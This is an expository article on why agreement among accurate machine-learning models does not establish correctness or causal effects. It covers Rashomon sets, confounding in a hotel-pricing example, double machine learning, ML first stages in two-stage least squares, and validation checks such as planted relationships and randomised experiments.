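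The experiments used image classification rather than regression. The models agreed on most of the data while relying on different visual features, and some did better under new conditions. Identifying those models required outside knowledge or data from the new conditions, because error on familiar data could not distinguish them.

A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is close to the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that these models stay close to the best after a small shift in the inputs. With errors on a scale from 0 to 1, a model within 0.05 of the best stays within 0.1 of the new best if the shift has a KL divergence of at most 0.00125. For a normally distributed input, that allows the mean to move by only 0.05 standard deviations, so the theorem does not cover a move to a new country or a change in pricing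 policy.

Models in the set can also disagree about individual cases even when the data have not shifted. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes clinical models with similar average performance whose predictions could lead to the same patient being sent home or to intensive care. It found that larger models that improved accuracy also disagreed less. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reduces disagreement by correcting outlying labels, using validation data to correct local biases, and reconciling pairs of models that conflict. These steps make predictions more consistent, but the predictions can still be wrong.

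### Why agreement is not proof

In the bias-variance decomposition, disagreement among models reflects only variance. If the models average 2 units too high at some input and vary around that average by 0.1, using their spread to estimate the error gives 0.1, when the actual error is about 2. Retraining on the same data captures only part of the variance, since new data would also change the fit.

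*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives a regression example in which the true function, sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), completes more than seven cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and is simple after that. An ensemble of neural networks smoothed over many of the cycles. The networks' predictions were nearly the same where all of them were wrong, and their noise estimates included the leftover error, although the actual noise there was close to zero.

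In a regression on particle-physics amplitudes, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the same bias in individual networks and in their average. A larger network trained for longer had almost no bias, so the shared error came from the limits of the smaller design. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested independently trained models of a robot's motion. Their intervals for predictions 100 steps ahead should have contained the true value 68% of the time but did so only 15% of the time.

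Models built by different teams can share errors too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the median COVID-19 forecasting model improved on a simple baseline by 13%, the best model by 33%, and the combined forecast by 34%. Averaging N equally good models whose errors have correlation ρ multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. For 28 models, this reduces the typical error by 10% if the correlation is 0.8 and by 81% if the errors are independent.

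### An accurate model with the wrong effect

Every copy of a model will share an error if the cause is a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a hotel charges more when its town is busy. Let Z be how busy the town is, in standard deviations from the average. The hotel sets its price in euros at 120 + 30Z plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, and the number of rooms it sells is

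74 − 0.2 × price + 20Z

Raising the hotel's price by €10 loses two bookings. An analyst who has only prices and sales finds a slope of +0.4 bookings per euro, with an R² of 0.80. As in Shalizi's example with an unseen Z, more data would not correct this slope. The model forecasts sales well as long as the hotel keeps setting prices in the same way. But if the hotel adds €10 to every price, the model predicts four more bookings when there will be two fewer.

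### Double machine learning

If the hotel has recorded Z, the analyst can adjust for it. With many recorded variables and an unknown relationship, the analyst might want a flexible learner for this, but such learners shrink their estimates to reduce squared error. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, propose a method that keeps this shrinkage from badly distorting the effect. For the hotel, it works as follows:

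1. Split the nights at random into, say, five folds.
2. For each fold, use the other four to train one model that predicts sales from Z and another that predicts price from Z.
3. Subtract these predictions from the actual sales and prices in the fold that was left out.
4. Pool the folds and regress the sales residuals on the price residuals.

A night priced €10 above the level that Z predicts sells two fewer rooms than Z predicts, so the slope is −0.2.

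A simpler method would estimate the direct effect of Z on sales, subtract it, and regress the remainder on price. If shrinkage reduces the estimate from 20 to 19.8, 0.2Z remains in sales. Since price also rises with Z, the slope is off by 0.006. In double machine learning, any Z left in the sales residuals biases the slope only to the extent that the price residuals also contain Z, so the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If both predictions respond to Z 1% too weakly, the slope is off by only 0.0006.

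Double machine learning's advantage nearly disappears when the predictions are poor. With prediction errors of 10%, it is off by 0.055, compared with 0.060 for the simpler method. The usual theory requires both prediction errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that many learners have no such guarantee at their default settings.

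Separate folds matter because a flexible learner partly fits the noise in its training data, which distorts the residuals on that data. In one simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, two methods without separate folds produced 95% confidence intervals that missed the true effect in all 1,000 runs. With separate folds, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The estimate can also depend on the choice of learner. Ahrens and colleagues re-estimated how the pay offered for an online task affects the time it takes to fill, using 258,352 tasks and 12 learners. The estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1, but the two extremes had standard errors above 3, so they were more uninformative than contradictory. Both came from neural networks with a held-out R² below 0.02 for the outcome. Three versions of boosted trees reached an R² of about 0.86 and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. Choosing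 learners by low prediction error is sensible here because the method depends on accurate predictions of both the outcome and the treatment.

Low error does not show that the analyst recorded every confounder. The method assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that the treatment is as good as random among cases with the same recorded variables. If the hotel never recorded Z, the residuals still contain its influence and the slope stays at +0.4, however well the two models predict. The analyst could not detect this from the hotel's prices and sales, because a hotel where higher prices really did increase sales could produce the same data.

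### When a closer fit increases the bias

An instrument can sometimes deal with a confounder that nobody recorded. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome, such as a booking-site fee that changes a hotel's price for reasons unrelated to how busy the town is. Two-stage least squares first predicts the treatment from the instruments, then regresses the outcome on the predicted treatment. A better learner does not necessarily help, even though the first stage is a prediction problem.

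Lennon, Rubin and Waddell (2025), in *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS*, tested this in simulations with a true effect of 1. The table shows one of their cases with 100 instruments.

| First stage | Correlation of predicted and actual treatment | Average estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso selection, then least squares | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Least squares | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Boosted trees | 0.95 | 1.12 |
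| Neural network | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| None (confounding ignored) | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The correlations measure fit to the training data. A first stage that fitted the treatment perfectly would also reproduce its confounding, so the second stage would give 1.22, the same estimate as ignoring the confounding.

To explain how the random forest did even worse, Lennon and colleagues write the bias as

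[effect × Cov(p, t − p) + Cov(p, u)] / Var(p)

where t is the treatment, p is its prediction and u is the hidden part of the outcome. Least squares makes the first covariance exactly zero. For the random forest, the two covariances were 0.06 and 0.09 and the variance was 0.49, which gives a bias of about 0.31. Ignoring confounding gives 0.15/0.64, or about 0.23. Shrinkage does part of the damage. If a learner simply multiplied every treatment value by 0.8, the second-stage slope would rise by a quarter.

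Flexible learners can still help if the analyst predicts the treatment on separate folds and uses the prediction as an instrument, not as a replacement for the treatment. In a simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, boosted trees used this way did better than a linear first stage that also used separate folds. This approach requires the stronger assumption that the hidden causes are unrelated to every function of the instruments that the learner might find, not only to linear combinations of them.

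### What the remaining checks detect

| Check | What it can detect | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Behaviour that the data do not determine | An error that every copy shares |
| Out-of-distribution test | A pattern that holds only in the training conditions | An error that also fits the new conditions |
| Known limits and symmetries | Behaviour impossible for a correct model | A wrong model that obeys the same rules |
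| Planted relationship | A method that fails even when its assumptions hold | Real data that violate those assumptions |
| New experiment | A wrong causal effect, including one due to unrecorded confounders | A different effect in other people or conditions |

An out-of-distribution test needs measured outcomes from new conditions that differ in a way that could reveal the model's error. Data from a second hotel that also charges more on busy nights would support the slope of +0.4, but data from one with fixed seasonal prices might show that it is wrong.

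Researchers can check a model against known limits and symmetries without collecting new outcome data. Gravity should approach zero at great distances, so a force formula that does not contain the distance must be wrong. However, a formula with 1/r³ in place of 1/r² would pass this test. Economic theory usually predicts that sales fall as price rises, which makes the slope of +0.4 suspicious. If the effect of Z were 5 instead of 20, the slope would be −0.05, which has the expected sign but is only a quarter of the true size.

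Such knowledge can also restrict the model before fitting. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, argues that models of physical systems generalise only if they can express the short differential equation behind the data. Rowan assumes that such an equation exists, which is reasonable for heat flow but much less so for hotel bookings.

In a planted-relationship test, an analyst keeps the real inputs, generates outcomes from a known rule, and checks whether the whole procedure recovers that rule. Ahrens and colleagues did this with 9,915 American households, planting an average effect of about $6,889 from eligibility for a retirement savings plan. One method fitted a model of household assets, predicted each household's assets with and without eligibility, and averaged the difference. Its estimates were off by $595 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the planted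 effect 83% of the time. A version of double machine learning for yes-or-no treatments was off by $47 on average, and its intervals contained the effect 94.5% of the time.

The test was somewhat favourable to all the methods, because random forests both generated the planted relationship and estimated it. The simulation also assigned eligibility using only recorded variables, so it could not reveal hidden confounding in the real data. An analyst worried about this can also plant a hidden confounder and see how strong it must be to overturn the conclusion.

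A randomised experiment addresses hidden confounding. If the hotel adds €10 to its usual price on randomly chosen nights, those nights will be as busy on average as the others, whether or not anyone records Z. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of two bookings, the hotel would need about 780 nights in each group if it compared raw sales. It would need about 16 if it first subtracted a good prediction of sales based on Z, because Z explains most of the variation in this example. Lower prediction error therefore makes the estimate of the effect more precise when prices are randomised.

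Even a randomised experiment may leave some targets unsettled, such as which groups benefit from a treatment. *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (Christiansen and Weeks, 2020) used data from three randomised trials to look for groups whose business profits rose or fell when small loans became available. It found such groups in two of the trials with a penalised linear regression, but the finding did not hold up with a random forest, which performed worse and gave much more variable estimates. Random assignment made the treated and untreated households comparable, but the conclusions about which households gained still depended on the choice of learner.
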